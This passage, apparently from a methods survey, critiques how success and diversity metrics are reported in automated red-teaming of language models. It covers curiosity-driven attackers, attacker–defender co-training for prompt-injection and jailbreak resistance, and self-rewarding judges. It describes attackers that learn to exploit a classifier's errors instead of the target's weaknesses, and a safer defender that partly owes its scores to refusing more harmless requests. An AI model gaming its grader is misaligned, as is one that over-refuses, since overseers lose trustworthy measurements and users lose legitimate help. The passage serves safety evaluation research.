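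The argument depends on the term being an average, but the formula in the paper by Hong and colleagues is a sum. With a sum, each copy would lower the novelty reward by a full point, and a longer history would not dilute that effect. But the unusual prompt in the table would start with a novelty reward of 1,000, and toxicity would hardly matter. Hong and colleagues also describe their novelty rewards as bounded between 0 and 1, like the toxicity score, which fits an average much better than a sum over thousands of prompts.

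Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the wording term does not have this weakness. SelfBLEU uses the best match for each word sequence, so a single earlier copy makes a prompt score as a repeat. An attacker trained with both terms would lose reward for exact copies but could still restate one unusual idea in new words.

### A comparison at equal success rates

DiveR-CT, Zhao and colleagues' method, also sets a threshold for the average toxicity score instead of maximising it. The weight on toxicity rises when the attacker is below the threshold and drops when the attacker meets it, giving novelty more influence. Zhao and colleagues compared the methods at similar success rates, because an attacker can easily be more varied if it succeeds less often.

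Both the attacker and the target were GPT2-alpaca. Each run generated 512,000 prompts, all of which counted towards the success rate. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is a rescaled Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different meanings a sample contains. Higher numbers mean more variety in all three diversity columns.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of wording | Average distance in meaning | Vendi score for meaning |
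|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on toxicity | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, least weight on toxicity | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, lowest threshold | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

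DiveR-CT has the higher figure in every pairing, though some of the gaps are small. At the highest success rates, the difference in average distance is 0.018, within the standard errors of 0.024 and 0.012. The gap between curiosity and plain reinforcement learning is far larger. The curiosity method largely prevented the collapse it was designed to avoid, even if its meaning term was weak.

Further tests suggest that dilution explains only part of DiveR-CT's advantage. Zhao and colleagues ran DiveR-CT with an average over the whole history instead of the 16 nearest neighbours. At a success rate of about 69%, this version had a Vendi score of 0.117, compared with 0.123 for the full method and 0.084 for the curiosity method. Most of the gain at that success rate therefore seems to come from the threshold. When they instead added the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method, its Vendi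 score rose from 0.083 to 0.102, at success rates of 44% and 48%. How much each change appears to help depends on what else stays fixed, as with the attacker and defender in the invented co-training example.

The variant with the whole history had the largest average distance in meaning, 0.411, but less variety of wording than the full method. Zhao and colleagues point out that the variant trains on exactly this average. A comparison based on average distance alone would have favoured the reward they criticise.

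### Scoring the same prompts with another classifier

An attacker that maximises a classifier's score may learn the classifier's quirks instead of the target's weaknesses. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues rescored the responses to all the training prompts with a classifier that no attacker had trained against. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell the most. The drop was generally larger for attackers with high success rates in training, and in the group with the lowest rates, the success rate was sometimes higher under the new classifier. DiveR-CT had the highest success rate under the new classifier in all three groups.

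This re-test used a new classifier but kept the prompts from the whole run, so its results are still pooled scores. It is also unclear which classifier was used, because the main text names a hate-speech detector from DaNLP, a Danish-language project, while the appendix names an English one. A detector built for Danish might not classify English responses reliably.

### When the product is the data

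Zhao and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that a pooled score does not describe the final attacker. They say that the main output is "data rather than the policy itself". Their attacker's success rate rose and fell in waves as training alternated between meeting the threshold and missing it, and they see these waves as useful because each one may push the attacker towards new topics.

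If developers plan to keep all the prompts and discard the attacker, the right measure to report is the pooled score, the share of those prompts that succeeded. The last checkpoint's score could mislead them, because it depends on whether training stopped at a high or low point in a wave. The pooled score is the wrong measure if they plan to reuse the attacker, for example against the next version of the target.

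Even for a dataset, the success rate is not enough. Plain reinforcement learning had a success rate of 88.5%, or about 453,000 successful prompts per run, but its variety of wording was only 0.037, so most of those prompts must have been close variants of one another.

Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the data by training on it. They paired successful prompts with refusals, mixed these pairs with ordinary instructions in a ratio of one to two, and trained the target model on the mixture. They then tested the trained models on three existing collections of red-teaming prompts. Models trained on DiveR-CT's data resisted the attacks best, followed by those trained on data from the curiosity method and then from plain reinforcement learning. The models' general abilities did not suffer. This evaluation took place after training, used frozen references, and tested the dataset rather than the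 attacker.

### Testing finished attackers

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, three with each method. They then tested each finished attacker on 654 held-out goals, with ten attempts at each and no randomness in its choice of words. They used a moderation classifier to determine whether each attack had succeeded.

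Plain reinforcement learning succeeded in 96% of attempts, with a diversity score of 0.02. The curiosity method succeeded in 69%, with a diversity of 0.08. Its success rate varied by ±42 points, so at least one of the three attackers must have done far worse than the others. Success was high on the first attempt at a goal and then dropped. Beutel and colleagues' own method gives the attacker a specific goal and rewards it for trying different approaches. It succeeded in 86% of attempts, with a diversity of 0.15.

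These results do not contradict those of Hong and colleagues, because the set-ups differ in several ways. The curiosity attackers had not been trained to make ten attempts in a row, which may explain the drop after the first attempt. Beutel and colleagues also tested a related method that compared new prompts only with those from the last ten batches, not with the full history.

Beutel and colleagues' test does show how much a pooled diversity score can miss. The curiosity method's prompts looked "fairly uniform to the human eye", although their diversity score was four times that of plain reinforcement learning. The choice of judge mattered even more. When they judged attacks by whether they achieved their stated goal, instead of whether the response triggered the moderation classifier, the curiosity method's success rate was 1%. That is a harsh test for a method that was not trained on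 the goals, but it shows that the 69% measures how often responses triggered one classifier.

### Polite replies scored as toxic

The same doubt applies to a result that Hong and colleagues present as a surprise. They attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model that Meta had trained to avoid toxic responses and that scored 0% for toxicity in Meta's tests. They used the same toxicity classifier as Meta so that the results would be comparable. The curiosity method found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier rated as toxic.

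The four examples in the main text make the count hard to interpret. The highest-scoring response, at 94%, thanks the user for the question and explains that a language model cannot become a doctor. Another, at 51%, politely declines to discuss college football, claiming it is not a real activity. One of the four comes closer to an insult, saying that people in a certain job have no personal life. But the replies mostly follow the target's instructions to point out when a question makes no sense, and a human reader would probably call them confused rather than toxic.

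Zhao and colleagues' examples show the same problem more clearly. In them, the same classifier gave toxicity scores between 64% and 83% to several plain refusals from Llama models. An attacker that receives such scores as rewards learns to provoke refusals.

A small classifier error rate is enough to produce a count like 196. If the run against LLaMA2 generated 40,000 test cases, as the other experiments with instructions did, 196 is about 0.5% of them. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 200 would count about 200 toxic responses in a run of that size, even if the model gave none. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it rewards the attacker for eliciting responses that the classifier wrongly flags. Beutel and colleagues also warn that an attacker may get credit for finding weaknesses in the grader, and they call this an open problem.

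Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people to attack the model for five minutes each. None of their 100 test cases produced a response that scored above 50%, and the paper takes this as a sign of the strength of automated red teaming. But at a success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts would all fail 61% of the time, so the trial is too small to show that people do worse than the automated attacker.

### Shorter memories and fixed lists

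Later work has changed what counts as the past. Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, describe a system in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates attacks. After each five-minute cycle, the system computes

score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + category coverage + target coverage)

Novelty is the share of prompts whose similarity to every prompt from the last three cycles is below 0.85. A single close match makes a prompt count as old, so dissimilar prompts in the history can't dilute the match. But the comparison excludes anything older than three cycles, so a program that rotated through four sufficiently different styles, one per cycle, would always count as completely novel.

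The agent keeps an edit if the new score is higher than the previous cycle's, even though the two cycles measure novelty against different references. If a program's prompts are all new in one cycle and the agent reruns it unchanged, generating similar prompts, novelty drops from 1 to 0 and the score falls by 0.1. An edited program that also got no credit for novelty would need a success rate about 17 percentage points higher to make up the loss. In one experiment, each new type of attack the agent added restored novelty for only one or two cycles.

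Gautam and colleagues do not rely on this score for their main results. They selected 200 successful prompts from each of two runs and retested them three times on 11 models. The first run's prompts succeeded in 80.5% of attempts on average against the four models they were developed on, but in only 40.0% against five held-out models. The second run's prompts, developed on two harder targets, averaged 35.7% on the held-out models.

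Every prompt in these sets had already succeeded once, but when Gautam and colleagues replayed prompts against the two harder targets, only about 29% succeeded on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini, because the models' responses vary between attempts. The average success rate of a whole set varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points between repeats. A list of past successes therefore overstates how reliably each prompt works, even if neither the target nor the judge has changed.

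Beutel and colleagues measure each attack's diversity by comparing it with the attacker's earlier attempts at the same goal. They then rescale the results within each batch, subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so an average attack always earns a diversity reward of 0.5. If every attack became more diverse by the same amount, the logged reward would not change. The reward can still guide training, but it does not show whether diversity has improved over the run.

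Novelty can also be measured against a reference from outside the run. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) compare findings with their starting prompts, patterns in public benchmarks and known families of attack. Expert annotators rate each finding's novelty from 1 to 10. Limited to 1,000 prompts against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, their system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 of them novel.

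Because this reference list is fixed, a finding's novelty does not depend on when in the run it was found. But the list does not stop an attacker from repeating its own discoveries, so Wei and colleagues also require a minimum level of diversity among the prompts. Without that requirement, the number of novel findings fell from 12 to 6, and the system found vulnerabilities in only four of its six categories.

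A fixed list also goes out of date. An attack that became public after the researchers compiled the list would still count as novel. If they added it, they would have to re-rate earlier findings before comparing them with new ones.

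## Attackers and defenders trained together

In curiosity-driven red teaming, the target model stays frozen and only the record of past prompts changes. Co-training also changes the target. In each round, the attacker trains on the judge's verdicts, and the defender trains to resist the attacks that succeeded. Developers use this method because a defender trained on a fixed list of attacks may learn to resist only those attacks.

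When an attacker and defender are trained together, the training log contains the attack success rate against the current defender. That rate depends on both models, so it measures their relative strength rather than the strength of either one. A rising curve can be misleading, and so can a flat one, which can hide large gains by both models, as in the invented example where the rate stays at 20%.

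### Rising and flat curves with a better defender

*CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of co-training in which the defender improved even though the attacker's success rate climbed from 51% to 62% and then 76%. Against five held-out attack methods, the defender's average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how far a response fulfils a harmful request, fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. The attacker's successes also scored lower on StrongREJECT, falling from 0.47 to 0.22. The attacker needed more attempts to succeed as the defender improved. If the success rate counts goals instead of attempts, the extra attempts alone would raise it.

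The rising curve in *CoER* also coincided with a better defender. The paper tested fixed checkpoints against an attacker with frozen parameters, which succeeded in 41.3% of cases against the original model and 25.8% against the co-trained defender. A later stage of training on demonstrations of safe behaviour cut this to 0.2%, so co-training does not account for the whole improvement.

The researchers did use the log once, to choose the defender from step 430, where its training reward was highest. The defender earned that reward against the attackers it faced at that step, so the peak may reflect weak attackers instead of a strong defender. Mixing in older attackers, as *CoER* does, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

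*FORK* (2026) updated an attacker and a guardrail in turn, four times each, and then played every attacker checkpoint against every guardrail checkpoint. The average success rate across all attackers fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 36.5% after one guardrail update and 32.7% after two, then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Yet each new attacker did better than its predecessor against the guardrail it had trained on, with gains of 1.6, 4.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The test used 65 pairs from the training data, so these gains amount to about one, three and one extra successes. No single attacker was the strongest against every guardrail.

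### Tava's three runs

Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, Phi-4-mini, in three separate runs. Each run had 12 rounds of two attacker updates followed by one defender update. Before every attacker update, the attacker generated 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and a classifier judged the current defender's responses.

The attacker learned by group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attack with the others written for the same goal. An attack's reward r is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the update weights it by its advantage:

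advantage = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7, compared with only about 0.6 if 12 succeed. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. The share of goals that provided a learning signal rose from 39% to 89% over training.

Tava recorded success in two ways. The first scored all 36,864 training attacks in a run, each against the defender as it was at that point in training. The second scored eight attempts at each of 26 development goals, which the attacker did not train on, against a frozen copy of the untrained defender.

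Diversity had a frozen reference too, the attacks of the untrained attacker. An encoder turns each attack into a vector, and d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between the attacks that checkpoint u wrote for goal b. Attack diversity retention (ADR) is then

ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were before training.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
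| Success of all training attacks, changing defender | 33.5% | 17.3% | 25.2% |
| First-attempt success, frozen defender, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success, frozen defender, last checkpoint | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| Goals with a success in eight attempts, frozen defender, last checkpoint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ADR, last checkpoint | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ADR adjusted for attack length, last checkpoint | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

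Against the frozen defender, the attackers went from almost never succeeding at the first attempt to succeeding on most goals. The pooled figures make them look mediocre.

The attacks also lost more than a third of their variety. Part of that loss comes from their growing to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, because longer attacks sit closer together in the encoder's space even before training. Among attacks of similar length, the loss is nearer 30%. This adjustment is rough, since in two of the runs nearly all the late attacks fell into the longest length band, which has no upper limit.

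### What the gap between the two success rates contains

Across the three runs, 25% of training attacks succeeded, compared with 71% of first attempts by the final attackers against the frozen defender. This gap of about 45 points doesn't isolate the effect of the changing defender, because the two rates differ in other ways too.

Pooling over time explains about a third of the gap, because the pooled figure averages the attacker's results from early and late in training. The median success rate in training rose from 4.2% over the first three updates to 40.1% over the last three. Using only the last three updates shrinks the gap to about 30 percentage points.

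Those 30 points still reflect both the defender's improvement and a change of goals. Since the attacker practised on the same 96 goals in every update, it should do better on them than on new ones, which would make the defender's improvement look smaller than it was. But Tava drew the 26 development goals at random, and they may happen to be easier.

With 26 goals, one success changes the score by almost four percentage points. Run 2's 58% is 15 goals out of 26, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 74%. Run 1's final attacker scored 73% on one set of attacks and 85% on another set drawn for the last diversity check, although the attacker and the frozen defender were the same both times.

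The decision to end training also depended on the results. Tava stopped after the checkpoints at update 22 showed a clear loss of diversity in every run, though the budget was also a factor. Stopping when an effect looks strong tends to exaggerate it. Tava had set aside 208 test goals from the same collection and 172 from another but never scored the attackers on them, so all the published results come from goals that had already influenced a decision.

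Measuring the defender's contribution to the change in score would take one more match, because both terms in the equation that splits the change have to use the same goals. Tava could play the final attackers against the final defenders on the 26 development goals, or against the untrained defender on the 96 training goals. Without one of these matches, the results show that the attackers became much stronger against the original defender, but not how much the defenders improved.

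### GPT-Red's training curve and frozen tests

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe co-training at a far larger scale. GPT-Red is an OpenAI model that specialises in finding prompt injections, which are inputs that get a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. An injection can be direct, arriving in a message to the model, or indirect, placed in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

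Wallace and colleagues ran smaller controlled experiments to study how attackers and defenders develop, and plotted three measures. The first is the attacker's success during training against one defender, which repeatedly climbs and then dips. They call this pattern healthy and match the dips to moments when the defender learned to resist the current attacks.

The curve alone could not support that description, because it would also dip if the attacker switched from a reliable approach to a worse one or if an update damaged the attacker. The researchers read the attacks, which helps rule out these explanations, and the other two plots use references that stay fixed during training.

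One of these plots shows the defender's robustness on held-out direct injections, which rose almost steadily. It rose faster and ended higher than it did for defenders trained against a frozen attacker, whether or not that attacker could query the defender while working. The remaining plot shows how successive attacker checkpoints performed against earlier and later defenders, as in a cross-play matrix. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, so the attacker had not just learned to beat its latest opponent. This evidence covers only one type of task, but it shows each side's progress separately, which the training curve cannot do.

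### How independent the tests of GPT-5.6 are

Once GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues then tested that model in several ways:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and one whole domain, agentic coding | GPT-Red | resisted over 50% in each, and up to 89% |
| New red-teaming exercise on indirect injections | GPT-Red, with access to the model under attack | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
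| One difficult class of direct injections | GPT-Red | resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Replayed attacks from a public competition | people | resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), adds that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That test counted all of GPT-Red's attempts in a broad set of environments, whereas the tests in the table's first row, which imply failure rates of 11% to nearly 50%, included attacks chosen for their strength.

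Most of these attacks were not in GPT-5.6's training data, but they come from GPT-Red, the same model that wrote the training attacks. For one test, the researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than a random split, but it does not separate attacks by kind, so a strong attack in the test may be a better version of a weak one in the training data. Holding out whole datasets and the coding domain changes the situations in which GPT-5.6 is tested, but GPT-Red still writes the attacks.

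The order of training also favours the defender. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so only the defender's parameters had adapted to its opponent. This resembles the match between the first attacker and the last defender in the invented cross-play table, where the attack success rate was only 2%. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks during the exercise, which partly offsets this disadvantage. Further training against GPT-5.6 might raise GPT-Red's success rate well above 4%.

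The comparison of GPT-Red's success rate across model generations has a related weakness. OpenAI had used precursors of GPT-Red to train several earlier models, so newer models had generally seen attacks from attackers more closely related to it. The steady fall in its success rate is good evidence that the models learned to resist this family of attackers, but it doesn't show how much of that resistance carries over to unrelated ones.

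The competition attacks are the most independent test because people wrote them, but they were a weaker challenge. In OpenAI's replica of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers did so in 13%. The human attacks were also fixed texts, so nobody could revise them after seeing GPT-5.6's responses. One of the direct-injection benchmarks also came from outside OpenAI, and the other five consisted of new attacks by GPT-Red.

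A stronger test would have another team develop an attacker without GPT-Red's data, then train it against the frozen GPT-5.6. Training a new attacker matters because strengthened versions of the Go program KataGo still lost to newly trained opponents.

### Self-RedTeam's curves and benchmarks

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. In its method, Self-RedTeam, the model rewrites a request as an attack and then responds to it. A classifier called WildGuard judges the exchange. Because the two roles share parameters, every update can change both the attacker and the defender.

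In training, the defender starts badly and improves until almost all its responses are harmless, while the attacker's success declines. That near-100% harmlessness rate did not carry over to the benchmarks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, training reduced the attack success rate from 87% to 54% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, from 86% to 49% for the one with 7 billion, and from 74% to 37% for the one with 14 billion. An automated attack method that works over several turns of conversation succeeded on 62% to 80% of goals against the same three trained models.

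As a control, Liu and colleagues also trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, and its harmlessness score in training quickly became almost perfect. In the 14-billion-parameter comparison, attacks from the WildJailbreak benchmark succeeded 51% of the time against that defender and 27% of the time against one trained by self-play. The two defenders finished training with nearly the same score because each had learned to handle its own opponents, so the difference between them is visible only on the benchmark.

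### The Self-RedTeam safety theorem

In the game, the reward model gives a response −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise this score and the attacker tries to lower it. Liu and colleagues also prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone, responds safely to every possible prompt.

The proof is by contradiction:

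1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt draws an unsafe response, which scores −1.
2. An attacker that always sends this prompt would hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's score at equilibrium is also −1.
3. A defender that refused every request would score at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusal, so the two strategies were not at equilibrium.

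The argument depends on refusals never scoring below zero. In the actual training, the defender loses points for refusing a harmless request, so the assumption holds only if that penalty is no larger than the reward for a harmless response. The theorem also defines a response as safe if the reward model classifies it as safe. If the reward model wrongly classifies a dangerous response as safe, an equilibrium defender may give that response every time.

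Another gap is that the proof treats the defender as giving one fixed response to each prompt, while language models usually draw their responses at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt to which the best reply is a refusal, worth 0. To a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender gives an unsafe response, worth −1, 40% of the time and a safe and helpful one, worth 1, the rest of the time. Its average score on the second prompt is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it. The defender gains nothing by improving its responses to a prompt it never receives, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The theorem therefore holds for a defender that always gives the same response to a given prompt. For a defender that responds at random, it guarantees only an average score of at least zero on each prompt.

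Even when these conditions are met, the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they cite the harmlessness rate, which settles near 100%, and the benchmark gains as a sign that training was moving towards the safe region.

A flat training curve is weak evidence that the attacker and defender have reached an equilibrium. It shows that the current updates are no longer changing the balance between them. An equilibrium requires that no attacker of any kind could do better, and training tests the defender only against the attackers it produces.

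The benchmark results are evidence against equilibrium. If the theorem applied to the finished models, no prompt would draw a response that the reward model would label unsafe. WildGuard, the training judge, also scored the WildJailbreak tests, and it labeled responses to more than a third of the prompts unsafe for each of the three Qwen models. Those models were therefore not at the equilibrium the theorem describes, unless the rules of the game would have prevented the attacker from writing such prompts.

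### AdvGRPO and the choice of a checkpoint

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that trains separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. A language model scores each response from 0 to 1 for how far it achieves the harmful goal. The attacker earns rewards for high scores and the defender for low ones. The defender also earns rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests.

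The attacker trains alone before co-training begins, so its reward starts high and falls as the defender learns. The rewards then fluctuate and settle after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the defender from the point where the attack reward levels off because, they argue, neither side improves after that. A plateau does not show this, because the reward can also level off when both sides improve at the same pace. They also give a stronger reason, which is that continued training might overfit the defender to a narrow set of attacks. Scoring several checkpoints on a separate development set would show when overfitting begins.

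The paper does test the chosen defenders on separate benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that succeeded against defenders built on the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It includes AdvGame, the method from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which also trains two separate models but does not require one side's gain to equal the other's loss.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
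|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.6 | 22.0 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 |

AdvGRPO's training curves level off, but its attack success rates still range from about 2% to 32%, depending on the benchmark. AdvGame has the best safety figures, although the Self-RedTeam theorem does not cover its kind of game. On one test, AdvGame complied with fewer harmless requests than AdvGRPO (81.2% against 95.6% or 93.6%), so part of its safety advantage may come from refusing more often.

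A defender can also do well in training because its attacker is weak. When Bullwinkel and colleagues started co-training with an untrained attacker, the defenders dominated, but they did worse on all four safety benchmarks than defenders that had faced a trained attacker from the start. On WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average against the first group, compared with 21.8% against the second. The first average comes from three runs with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

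### Why attacks become less diverse

Success rates in training do not show whether an attacker succeeds in many ways or only one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers converged on a few ways of framing a request, and they suspect that this left the defender weak against DAN, whose prompts look different. A defender trained against only one kind of attack can lower the success rate without getting better at resisting others.

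Two attempted remedies made the attacker's choice of words more random. One left diversity unchanged. The other raised the average distance between attacks from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the new attacks mostly reworded the same few ideas. These attackers had trained against a frozen model, which suggests that attacks can lose diversity even when the defender doesn't change.

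Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested this by repeating the earlier set-up with and without defender updates. After 12 attacker updates, ADR was 0.891 with co-training and 0.496 with a frozen defender. Tava scored every attacker's success on the development goals against the same untrained defender, so those scores are comparable between the two conditions. Defender updates seem to delay the narrowing, perhaps because the attacker has to look for a new attack when an old one stops working.

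However, each condition had only one run. In the three earlier runs with the same co-training set-up, ADR had dipped below 0.75 by update 10, 11 or 12. The new co-trained run was therefore unusually diverse at that stage, and some of the difference may be luck.

Tava traces the narrowing of attacks to the reward. From the first update on, successful attacks were less varied than the full set of attacks. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled an earlier failure, even when the defender was frozen. GRPO makes successful attacks more likely and does not reward variety, so each update can strengthen the existing preference. Halving the attacker's learning rate made little difference. Tava does not claim to have proved the cause, which would take an experiment that changed the reward.

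Two other projects found more diverse attacks when the attacker faced changing or varied defenders. Liu and colleagues report that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers with a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when that defender was learning too. Adding defenders with different weaknesses broadened the range. When they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed against the others.

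These results are consistent with a moving defender slowing the loss of diversity but not reliably preventing it. The sizes of the effects are hard to compare because each project measures diversity differently. Even within Tava's earlier study, the first and third runs ended with almost the same ADR (0.64 and 0.62), but the most common of seven categories made up 79% of successful attacks in one and 32% in the other.

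## Judges, reward models and rating pools that change

Most of the co-training projects kept their judge fixed while the attacker and defender changed. But developers sometimes retrain a judge during the run, and a company that hosts the judge may replace it with a new version. Even a judge that never changes can stop being a good measure if the model learns to raise its score without getting better at the task.

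### Reward models retrained between rounds

Developers often train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, normally freezing the reward model before this step. As the language model changes, however, its answers become unlike any that people compared, and the reward model's predictions become less reliable. In iterated reward modelling, developers therefore collect comparisons of the latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model.

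Reward models usually learn from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(y) is the reward for answer y:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y)))

As with Elo ratings, only the difference between two rewards affects the prediction. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every prediction the same, so the comparisons do not determine where zero lies. Two reward models from successive rounds could agree on every comparison even if one gave an answer 1 point and the other gave it 6. The average reward in the log could therefore rise from 1 to 6 between those rounds without any change in the language model.

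Subtracting a constant from the logged scores would not make two rounds comparable. People compare answers to the same prompt, so the zero point may shift by a different amount for each prompt. The gaps between answers can also change in size. A gap of 1.1 means the better answer wins 75% of comparisons, and a gap of 2.2 means it wins 90%, so a reward model trained on raters who agree more often will spread the same answers further apart. To compare two rounds, developers need the new reward model's scores for the old model's answers, which the training log doesn't include.

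### Language models that score themselves

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did without a separate reward model. Their language model judges its own answers, so that the judge can improve along with the writer. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer.
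2. Give the resulting model new prompts. It writes four answers to each and scores every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average is the reward.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, discard ties, and train the model to prefer the first.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new model as both writer and judge.

The second model learned from 3,964 pairs that the first had scored, and the third from 6,942 pairs that the second had scored.

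The training depends only on which answers score highest and lowest, so a judge that became half a point more generous to every answer would mostly choose the same pairs and do little harm. The average score in the log would still rise by half a point. If the first model gave its own answers 3.5 on average and the second gave its own 4.0, nobody could tell from those averages whether the answers had improved or the judge had become more lenient.

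Yuan and colleagues measured progress with outside tests instead. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10. The last three rows of the table give results on tests with fixed correct answers.

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
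| Agreement with human preferences, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of AlpacaEval answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 |

GPT-4 rated each new model above the previous one. The third model beat the second in 47.7% of comparisons and lost in 12.5%, with the rest tied. But general knowledge did not improve, and scores in mathematics and science fell. Answers also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues note that length is known to correlate with estimated quality, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

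Human judges agreed with GPT-4 that later models had a larger advantage over a baseline. But the check covered only 50 prompts, the judges were the researchers themselves (though they did not know which model had written each answer), and people, too, may favour longer answers.

The judge's agreement with human preferences rose by three percentage points over the two rounds of self-training, but some of that rise may be chance because the evaluation set had 541 examples. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered far more. A baseline model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when instructed to add up points for separate qualities, but on only 26.6% when instructed to choose among five descriptions of quality. Freezing a judge therefore requires fixing its instructions as well as its parameters.

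### Why a model's approval of its own answers can rise

A theoretical analysis from 2026, *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, uses a simpler self-reward that makes the problem easy to calculate. In round t, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

r_t(y | x) = log π_t(y | x)

The next model trains so that its preference for one answer over another grows in line with the difference between their rewards.

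Suppose that the model chooses between two answers, A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. In the simplest version, the change in the log of the ratio between the two probabilities equals the difference in reward, which is the log of the ratio itself. Each round therefore squares the ratio, from 1.5 to 2.25 and then to about 5.1:

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
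| Probability of A | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Probability of B | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Average self-reward | −0.67 | −0.62 | −0.45 |

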